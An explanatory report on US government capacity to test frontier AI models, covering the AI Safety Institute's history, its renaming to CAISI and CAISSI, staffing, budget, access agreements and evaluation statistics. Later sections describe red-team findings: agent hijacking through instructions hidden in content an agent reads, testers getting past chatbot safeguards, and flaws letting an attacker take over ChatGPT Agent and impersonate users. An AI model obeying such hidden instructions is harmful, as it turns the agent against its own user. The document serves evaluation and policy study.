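# US government capacity to test American frontier AI models, from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI and its successor

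## What government testing of frontier models is, and who does it in Washington

Government testing of frontier AI models means that public employees, not just the developers, examine what a model can do and how easily people can misuse it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build these models, so officials who want to examine a new one before its public release depend on the company for access.

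A small center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, does the civilian testing. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a classified testing effort, which the National Security Agency (NSA) leads.

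Two open questions are what Washington uses its testing capacity for and whether the value of that capacity depends on China's intentions. The second arises partly from how officials describe the work. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) groups together, among the center's tasks, evaluations of American models, "adversary AI systems" and international AI competition. People who believe in a race with China may see testing as part of winning it. Those who hope for an agreement with Beijing might consider the same spending a waste, or might notice that checking an agreement about AI models requires people who know how to test them.

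### The basic terms

Which models count as "frontier" changes as models improve. In April 2026 the label covered Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had opened to only about 40 organizations because of its potentially dangerous hacking abilities (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or adding filters that catch dangerous questions and answers. Ability and safeguards need separate tests because a model may be able to explain how to make a poison but refuse to do so.

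DualChem tests both models' abilities and their safeguards. It is a benchmark, roughly a standardized exam for AI models, with 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI published in October 2026 under a partnership with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The questions concern "dual-use" chemistry, where the same procedure could yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best got about 67% right. Scale also found that models answered most questions even when they had flagged them as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

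Such a score warrants some caution because evaluation methods are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, written by the center's staff, said that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible were only beginning to emerge. The staff were still collecting public comments on their first draft in March 2026.

A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model. At that stage only the developer has the model, so outside testers need its cooperation. The center also tests open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, after their release. One was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Testers can examine such a model without the developer's cooperation, but by then everyone else has access to it too, and nobody can recall the copies.

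Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Testers write better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser or a place to run code, and let it try many times. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but a model that fails may still have the ability if the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. Suppose two people who know nothing about plumbing each try to fix a leaking tap. One has only a search engine and takes the whole afternoon. The other also has a plumber on the phone and takes half an hour. The time saved is the uplift from the phone call. A professional plumber would get almost no uplift from the same call.

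So a figure for uplift means little unless one knows who the person was and what help they already had. Uplift also differs from an exam score, because a model can answer a question perfectly and add nothing to what a novice would have found on the web. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare the results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call randomized trials of this kind, and similar methods, "human uplift studies". Laboratories still use "uplift" in different ways, and some apply it to gains from one model version to the next. In November 2026 the center opened its own draft guidance for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence.

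### Company tests, private tests and licenses

Developers test their own models, and in some ways nobody is better placed to do it, because they have complete access and know how they trained them. But they also have a product to sell, and they choose what to disclose unless an agreement or law requires disclosure. A government that cannot run its own tests has to rely on the results the companies report. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Two months later his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

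Private evaluators are separate from both the developer and the government, but some work closely with the government. Scale AI built DualChem under a February 2025 research agreement with the center. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale contributed its experience in building tests. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy and government relations, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning that their scores partly reflect memory of questions they have already encountered. Fenkell's company sells testing infrastructure to governments, so he has an interest in the argument, but it is sound. He also said that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions itself. Even when a contractor writes the test, officials need enough expertise of their own to interpret the scores.

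Licensing, unlike testing, bars a developer from releasing a model until the government permits it. Licensing requires authority, the legal power to require something of a developer. Testing requires technical capacity, meaning the staff, access, computing power, secure facilities and test sets that let a government examine a model and interpret the result. A government can have either one without the other. It could require permits for models it has no means of examining, or measure a model in detail without having the power to delay its release.

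The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both tests cars and regulates them. It crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The center does something like the crash test, but it has no power to set binding standards for the models it examines. Some Trump administration officials floated a stronger arrangement in 2026, an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, as Tech Policy Press recalled in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order Trump signed that June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), includes a clause against reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers choose whether to take part, and the Congressional Research Service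 pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this leaves a gap wherever a major developer declines.

### The agencies

NIST is a measurement agency that calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials and helps industry write voluntary standards. The center, which is part of NIST, signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center receives $10 million a year. As of November 2026, it had no permanent director, so the head of NIST was filling in.

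The NSA, the Defense Department's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, leads the classified testing of what AI models can do in cyber operations. After consulting other officials, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber capability.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees the defense of civilian federal networks and can issue binding directives to the agencies that run them. Its officials also help design the classified tests and work to get defensive tools to organizations such as rural hospitals and local utilities.

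The center's closest foreign counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, which also began as an AI Safety Institute. Its annual budget is about eight times the center's. The two have tested models together, and NIST lists a joint pre-deployment evaluation from before either was renamed.

### How the AI Safety Institute began

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on October 30, 2023. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, announced the new institute in a speech, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit*. Some of the groundwork dated from July, when leading American companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety and security that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had helped to obtain.

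The U.S. Department of Commerce's founding announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), put the institute in charge of federal work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The department also wanted standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments where outside researchers could study emerging risks. Raimondo presented the institute as an extension of NIST's long record in developing standards. Placing the institute at NIST brought in people who knew measurement, but it also meant the institute would work mostly by agreement, since NIST does not regulate AI companies.

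From the start, the institute was instructed to coordinate with its British counterpart and similar bodies in allied countries. In May 2024, as a second summit opened in Seoul, Raimondo announced plans for a global network of such institutes (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). By then the American institute had a presence in the San Francisco area. A year after Biden's order, the Commerce Department reported that it had staffed the institute and created an AI safety consortium of about 280 members.

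A pair of agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI mattered more for testing. They gave NIST a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute survived.

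### Timeline

- **November 1, 2023:** Harris announces the US AI Safety Institute on a visit to Britain.
- **May 2024:** Raimondo publishes the institute's strategic vision.
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI.
- **June 3, 2025:** Lutnick announces that the institute will become CAISI.
- **April 2026:** The Commerce Department drops Collin Burns as CAISI's incoming director and selects Chris Fall.
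- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **September 29, 2026:** Trump makes "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
- **October 12, 2026:** News breaks of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
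- **November 24, 2026:** CAISSI opens its draft guidance on uplift for comment until February 22, 2027.
- **December 6, 2026:** Some federal agencies still use "AI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

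## What a state needs in order to test a model itself

Technical capacity has five parts: skilled staff, access to the model, computing power, secure facilities, and test sets that the model was not trained on. If any of these is missing, the test cannot be run or its score cannot be trusted. By 2026 the center had some of each. It borrows much of this from other agencies and outside partners. Staff and model access are the parts it needs most and the easiest to lose.

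### Skilled staff

Anyone with a little programming experience can run a published benchmark and report a percentage, but it is much harder to know whether the percentage means anything. According to IFP, a Washington think tank that estimated what the center's tasks would cost, testers need to do more than elicitation. They also have to read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it reached an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty, which an untrained tester would miss.

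People who can do this work are expensive. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top step of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, or about $350,000 a year with overheads. The UK institute pays everyone below its senior leaders at most £145,000, or about $195,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The two governments therefore offer almost the same pay, and AI companies offer more than either. Many of the British staff gave up pay packages worth millions. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the center should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". That is probably realistic, but people take their knowledge with them when their tours end.

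The center probably employs a few dozen people. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's staff at more than three times the center's, and UK AISI counts over 100 technical staff. Transformer describes the center's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

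Still, the difference in size may show in the results. Transformer noticed that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK institute found but none that the center found. This is weak evidence, since companies choose what to list and the center may have shared its findings privately.

#### The cuts of February 2025

Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025 after a year. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs at any moment, and that the institute was "gutted". Probationary employees are mostly recent hires with weak job protection, and the institute had many of them because it was little more than a year old. Fortune (2025)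 cited reports of as many as 500 dismissals among NIST's roughly 3,400 staff and called the institute "effectively done for".

These reports described planned cuts and don't establish how many people left. Fifteen months later, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that the center had gone through significant changes but had kept testing models.

#### Four directors in two years

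In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, and then dropped him. Mitchell reported that the department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding, but Transformer wrote that the White House removed him four days into the job. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cited a report in The Hill that attributed this to his ties to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

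The people who understand frontier models best have mostly worked at the companies that build them. A government may reasonably worry about having them test a former employer's models, but a rule against hiring them would exclude much of the talent. Britain had the same problem with Ian Hogarth, a tech investor and early backer of Anthropic who cofounded the UK institute and now chairs it. He sold his Anthropic shares after joining.

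Chris Fall, who got the job instead, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and later worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a Commerce Department official then said the appointment had been interim from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which named Fall as the center's "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director while still running NIST. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but they had not done so by November.

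The UK institute also has an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly the top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A testing body can function under a temporary head, but it is harder to do so when that person also runs all of NIST and the previous two appointees left within months.

### The budget

The center received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. House members who asked for more money in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) noted that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion in total, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. The center's funding comes out of that $55 million.

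It also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Published comparisons with Britain differ because they treat this loan differently. ABC News compared the UK institute's annual budget with the American institute's $10 million without the loan and got a ratio of eight to one. Transformer added half the loan, making $15 million, and got almost six to one. Both ratios put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million a year, so the £360 million that The Star mentions must cover several years.

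Proposals for the center's budget range widely:

| Amount per year | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| $15 million | The same with half of the loan added |
| $20 million | House bill to write the center into law, approved in committee in June 2026 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for basic evaluations and baseline standards |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
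| $84 million | IFP's estimate for everything the administration has asked of the center |
| About $100 million | Estimate by Representative Jay Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor |

The larger figures are rough. IFP based its estimates on conversations with testing organizations and on staffing at peers such as the UK institute. It applied one salary to everybody, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. IFP is also campaigning for the money. Obernolte proposed $100 million in committee and then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. (Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million.) But even the administration's request, drawn up before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was nearly double what the center had.

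### Access to the models

Without special access, a government tester has to wait for the public release and then gets the same product as any other customer, with the safeguards on. The institute obtained better access in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first agreements of their kind between the US government and industry.

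On May 5, 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. By then it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out what the center gets from the companies:

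- **Timing.** The center can evaluate models before their public release and go on testing them afterwards. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and some of the models were still unreleased.
- **Versions with reduced safeguards.** Developers "frequently" supply models with the safeguards weakened or taken out.
- **Classified settings.** The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

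Versions with reduced safeguards let testers measure a model's ability without interference from refusals. Testers frequently get these versions but may not always, so readers of the center's results need to know which version the testers used.

Much about the agreements remains private. NIST did not announce how long before release a company must hand over a model, or how much testers learn about its training. (Researchers at the UK institute are not told how the top models are trained.) According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or any controls it might impose in light of the results. Later that month the Commerce Department took down the section of its website describing the three new agreements, and Transformer could find no explanation.

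All five companies take part voluntarily. They have some reason to stay, since they get free testing from people with security expertise, and OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. But a company that dislikes a result can withdraw, which gives the center's staff a reason to be lenient with a company whose next model they hope to test.

An agreement with one agency also does little to get other agencies access. IFP found that CISA, the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic announced it. The UK institute, the only government body outside the United States with access, had published its findings within six days.

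### Computing power

Testers need to run each task many times, because a model may succeed only occasionally. Suppose a model can complete a hacking task one time in 20. A single attempt will fail 95% of the time, but 50 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of including at least one success. Each attempt may take the model hours, and every hour costs money. An attacker with a bigger budget could therefore discover abilities that the testers missed.

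In a research briefing summarized in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the UK institute advised readers always to interpret a model's measured cyber risk together with the computing budget used to measure it, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

IFP budgets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs. In its $84 million budget, that is a little under $6 million a year, more than a third of the center's total funding in 2026. If the UK institute is right about where the best information comes from, 8% may be too little.

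The center can seek help from the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories have some of the world's largest supercomputers. In October 2024, the department's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) announced an agreement between the two sides on safety research, testing and evaluation of advanced models. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the center into the Energy Department.

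### Secure facilities and borrowed experts

To grade a model's instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, testers need to know the correct answer. The answer key is therefore dangerous too, and in some fields it is classified. A model without safeguards also has to be protected from theft. Testers who lack secure rooms, secure networks and clearances have to use harmless substitute questions and guess how well the results predict the model's performance on dangerous ones.

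The center mostly borrows expertise from other parts of the government. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose experts give feedback on evaluations and may take part in them. They come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

Borrowing experts makes sense up to a point. NIST has no reason to employ its own nuclear weapons designers when the Energy Department already does, and IFP also expects the center to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other agencies. But borrowed experts still answer to their home agency. If that agency is busy, perhaps because a new model has alarmed everyone at once, they may be unavailable when the center needs them.

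### Questions the model has not seen

Models can memorize widely distributed tests, so evaluators try to keep their questions secret. For this reason, Gray Swan, a private company, publishes safety test scores in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but not the questions.

Even a secret test becomes less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined biology benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. It found that many of the tasks no longer gave useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in a group of hard tasks that still separated stronger models from weaker ones and that, in theory, are more relevant to real-world risk.

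That finding counts against IFP's assumption that a good set of tests will last for many years before it needs major updates. On that assumption, the center could hire engineers to build the tests and later move those engineers to other work. This looks optimistic at the current pace of progress, and the center will probably need people to write new questions all the time.

The center has at least some private test material. When it compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models in spring 2026, it used nine public benchmarks and one internal test, PortBench, in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language.

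It is hard to keep a test private when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send the questions there. The developer, however, does not want to hand over the model. In March 2026 the center signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If such methods work, they could ease the problem for both sides.

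### DualChem, and when outside help builds capacity

The center's research agreement with Scale AI, which produced DualChem, raises a harder problem, because outside help can either make a government more able to test models or leave that ability with the contractor.

According to *DualChem* (Sehwag 2026), Scale's own account, government experts helped decide the scope and the categories of question. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Besides the models, Scale tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who got about 32% of the tasks right unaided and about 48% with a model's help.

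That gain of 16 percentage points is substantial, but officials should interpret it carefully. The participants had chemistry degrees, so the figure does not show how much a complete beginner would gain. Models working alone averaged about 50%, which suggests that the people may have added little to what the model told them. Correct answers on a test also do not show that someone could produce a working procedure in a laboratory. A government chemist could raise all of these points in an afternoon, but an official without that training might report the 16-point gain to superiors without mentioning them.

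DualChem has built lasting capacity if the center can now run the test itself rather than rely on Scale as a supplier each time. To do that, the center needs to hold the questions and the answer key, be able to run them on an unreleased model in its own facilities, and employ someone who can spot a mistake in the key.

The public evidence is mixed. Government experts helped shape the benchmark and Scale kept the data private, but Scale also ran the models and published the findings. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields, giving the government a "governmentwide testing capacity". Scale would hold much of that capacity. It also builds testing tools for private companies and might one day have to grade a customer's model.

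IFP's budget sets contracts and grants at 10% of staff and overhead costs, which seems reasonable because it is enough to bring in specialists for particular jobs while keeping most of the work in-house. Between hiring and contracting, the center can also host guest researchers, who can teach the permanent staff while working beside them. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outside experts to come as guest researchers or apply for federal jobs.

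### An agency with full access and nobody to read the report

Suppose a developer gives an agency its model a month before release, a version without safeguards, and a complete report of the company's own tests. The agency has lawyers and capable administrators, but nobody who has ever evaluated a model. According to the report, the model tried 20 times to break into a simulated company network and failed every time. The agency's staff conclude in a memo that the model cannot break into such a network.

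They have no grounds for that conclusion. A model that succeeds one time in 20 would fail 20 attempts in a row about 36% of the time. The company may have stopped each attempt after an hour or given the model poor tools. The model may have refused in half the attempts, so those attempts measured its safeguards. A broken step in the simulated network may have made the task impossible. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating AI safety evaluations like any scientific experiment, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. The agency in this example can ask the developer both questions, but it cannot judge the answers.

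A state that has access to a model but no technical capacity can only repeat the developer's judgment of it. Even an honest developer makes mistakes, and its report on its own model will tend to leave out attacks its staff did not think of. Testers at the UK institute needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and extract hacking tips. They exposed a weakness that OpenAI's own staff had not fixed.

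If the government hired a contractor to read the report, it would still need someone able to judge the contractor's work. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would have the center license private organizations to audit models. That might spare the government a lot of testing, but the center would still need people good enough to recognize a bad auditor.

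The hard case does suggest that the minimum a state needs is fairly small. Checking a test takes fewer people than designing and running one, and a team of perhaps ten could find the doubtful results in a developer's report and rerun those tests. The team would have to run tests regularly to stay good at it, because the models and the techniques for eliciting their abilities change every few months. A team that small is also fragile. If three members took jobs at AI companies in the same summer, the agency could again be unable to defend the memos it writes.

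## How the tests are run and what they have found in American models

A capability test measures what a model can do without restrictions, so testers prefer a version with weakened safeguards. In a safeguard test, they use the version customers use and try to trick or persuade it into giving help it should withhold. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people perform a task.

The same model can look alarming in one of these tests and harmless in another, so a headline about a "dangerous" model means little unless readers know which test it refers to.

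### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the center has received an unreleased American model and wants to know whether the model could hack into companies. The numbers in this example are invented.

The testers first have to narrow the risk. "Hacking" covers everything from guessing a password to shutting down a power station, so they choose to test whether the model, working alone, can break into a small company's poorly defended network. The center's draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, also starts with this step. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's three stages as defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. A mistake in the first stage is hard to fix later because the other two stages depend on that one.

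Next they build 40 tasks. Each is a small simulated network with a flaw and a secret string of characters, called a flag, which the model should be able to read only after breaking in. Flags make scoring easy, but finding them is not quite the ability the officials care about. This is a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure. NIST gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests only on a model's accuracy at answering math problems.

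The testers also keep the tasks secret, and NIST now does this on a larger scale. In July 2026 it started a program that runs leading models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers and other experts can contribute the data.

The next step is elicitation, where the number of attempts can change the finding. If the model solves one of the harder tasks in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. It therefore has about a 65% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts, and about a 96% chance in 30.

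Which figure is most useful depends on the attacker. A spy who can't risk being caught may get only one attempt, so the 10% figure matters most. A criminal gang that can try thousands of companies at no risk needs the model to succeed only sometimes. Good testers report the success rates for a single attempt and for many, along with the number of attempts.

Scoring is simple here because a computer can check a flag. (A written answer in chemistry would need experts or another model to grade it, and graders make mistakes.) On the first attempt at each task, the model solves 12 of the 40, or 30%. Because 40 tasks is a small sample, the model might have solved 9 or 16 of a different 40 of the same kind. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For 12 out of 40, the range is roughly 18%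 to 45%.

A score also needs a baseline. If last year's model solved 9 of the same 40 tasks and the new one solved 12, the new one may be better, but the difference is only three tasks. If a professional can solve 35 of them in a week, the model is still far from replacing a professional, though it may have solved its 12 in an afternoon.

Interpretation takes the most judgment. After reading the model's records, the testers must assess how closely the simulated networks resemble real ones. Finally, they report to the developer, usually in private, so that it can fix any weaknesses before outsiders learn of them.

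### How precise a score is

The 18% to 45% range is the answer to one particular question, and people who report test scores often don't say which question they are answering. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the center's main paper on statistics, is about this problem.

The paper distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions that the test might have been drawn from. The range in the invented example describes generalized accuracy. If the officials cared only about those 40 tasks, the only uncertainty would be whether the model would do the same again, and they could remove most of it by running each task many times. Reruns cannot remove the uncertainty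 about other tasks, so the testers have to write more tasks to reduce it.

For national security, generalized accuracy is nearly always the right measure, since no attacker will use the center's 40 networks. NIST's *New Report* analyzes data from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks and finds that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those cases, one model did better on the test, but the result was not enough to conclude that it was better at that kind of question.

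The paper also recommends a method that is well established in other fields but that few AI evaluators use, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form it assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where p is the chance of a correct answer. If ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is about 73%. The computer estimates every ability and every difficulty together, from all the answers of all the models. This often gives narrower ranges than a plain average does, because it uses more of the information in the data. The price is a further set of assumptions, and if they are wrong the narrow range is misleading. Evaluators can at least check some of them.

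The estimates of difficulty are useful in themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, the difficulty ratings that question writers assigned were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A test of dangerous knowledge may have the same problem if its builders rely on experts to say which questions are hard.

The method can also distinguish consistent failures from erratic ones, a difference that an average score hides. The tested models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about simple tables and a set of logic puzzles. On the tables, a model tended to give consistent results on any one question, and some questions were much harder than others. On the logic puzzles, its results on the same question varied more. This difference would matter a great deal in a hacking test, because an attacker who keeps trying will get past erratic failures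 but mostly not consistent ones.

### How to measure uplift

An uplift study, like a drug trial, needs a comparison group to show how many participants would have succeeded without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts a framework that social scientists have used for decades. Researchers use it to check whether the difference between the groups is more than chance, whether the model caused it, whether they measured the right thing, and whether the result would hold for other people in other settings. Kelly and colleagues add a fifth principle, on transparency and on letting others repeat and verify the work.

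Chance is a bigger problem here than in a benchmark, because people cost more than computer runs and samples are therefore smaller. Suppose 30 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model and 30 without, and nine of the first group succeed against six of the second. That is a gain of ten percentage points, with a 95% interval from about minus 12 points to plus 32. The result is consistent with the model hurting the novices' performance, but also with it more than doubling their success rate. The researchers would need hundreds of people for a precise estimate, and the developer would probably have released a better model by the time they finished.

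Keeping the groups apart is also hard, because someone in the comparison group can open a chatbot on a phone. For the gravest risks, researchers can't ask novices to make the real thing, so they choose a harmless task with similar steps and then have to argue that it is similar enough.

The center's work on uplift extends beyond weapons. According to NIST, its Applied Systems team studies how much AI raises productivity across a range of tasks. The same study design can measure how much AI helps an accountant or a would-be poisoner, so the center can practice the method on harmless work. Its draft guidance on uplift is NIST SP 2400-801.

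### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first published government tests of American frontier models date from late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Both models are long obsolete, but the reports contain more detail about American models than most of what the center has published since.

The institutes tested both models in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and compared each with a few earlier models. For cyber operations, the American institute used 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. Claude solved 32.5% of them, while the best comparison model solved 35%. A month later, o1 solved 45%.

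OpenAI's o1 solved 18 tasks and the best comparison model solved 14. The intervals for their success rates, about 31% to 60% and 22% to 50%, overlap widely. Both models attempted the same challenges, so it is better to compare them task by task. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus others that none of them did, including three in cryptography. It therefore beat the best of them on four tasks and lost on none. If the two models were equally capable, four differences would all favor the same model one time in eight. This is decent evidence that o1 was better, but poor evidence of how much better.

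The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards, and from the beginning these results were more worrying than the capability results. Publicly known techniques got past the safeguards of the version they tested in most cases, which the American institute said was consistent with earlier research on other systems.

### Weaknesses that developers had missed

In January 2025 the American institute published a study of agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can act, for example by reading email and using websites. An attacker hijacks it by hiding instructions in something it will read, so that it works for the attacker instead of the user. Against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time. The best of the new attacks that testers designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, so testing with only the known attacks would have understated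 the risk.

The testers also tried each attack 25 times instead of once, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. It didn't rise further because some attacks worked nearly always and others hardly ever. If every attack had had the same 57% chance each time, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. Repetition helps most with tasks that a model sometimes solves, so calculations that treat all tasks alike exaggerate how much repetition helps.

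The best evidence that the center can find problems a developer has missed is from September 2025, when OpenAI said the center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. A skilled attacker could have combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking attack to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

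Anthropic also credited the two governments' testers in 2025 with finding several ways around its safeguards. It had given them early versions of the safeguards and information about how they worked. One workaround was general enough that Anthropic changed the design of the safeguards instead of just fixing that flaw.

OpenAI had no obvious motive to invent a serious flaw in its own product, though companies do have reasons to publicize such findings. Cooperating with the government makes them look responsible, and disclosing a flaw they have already fixed does them little harm. The findings came from people with a background in security who were attacking a whole product, and a benchmark score would not have revealed any of them.

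Less is public about the center's tests of American models in 2026. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and known risks, but Transformer found none of the center's findings in the cards it checked. On NIST's list of the center's 2026 publications, every assessment of a named model is of a Chinese one. The center has probably tested many American models and kept the results private, so outsiders have to judge that work mostly by what it did in 2024 and 2025.

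### Hacking ability in 2026

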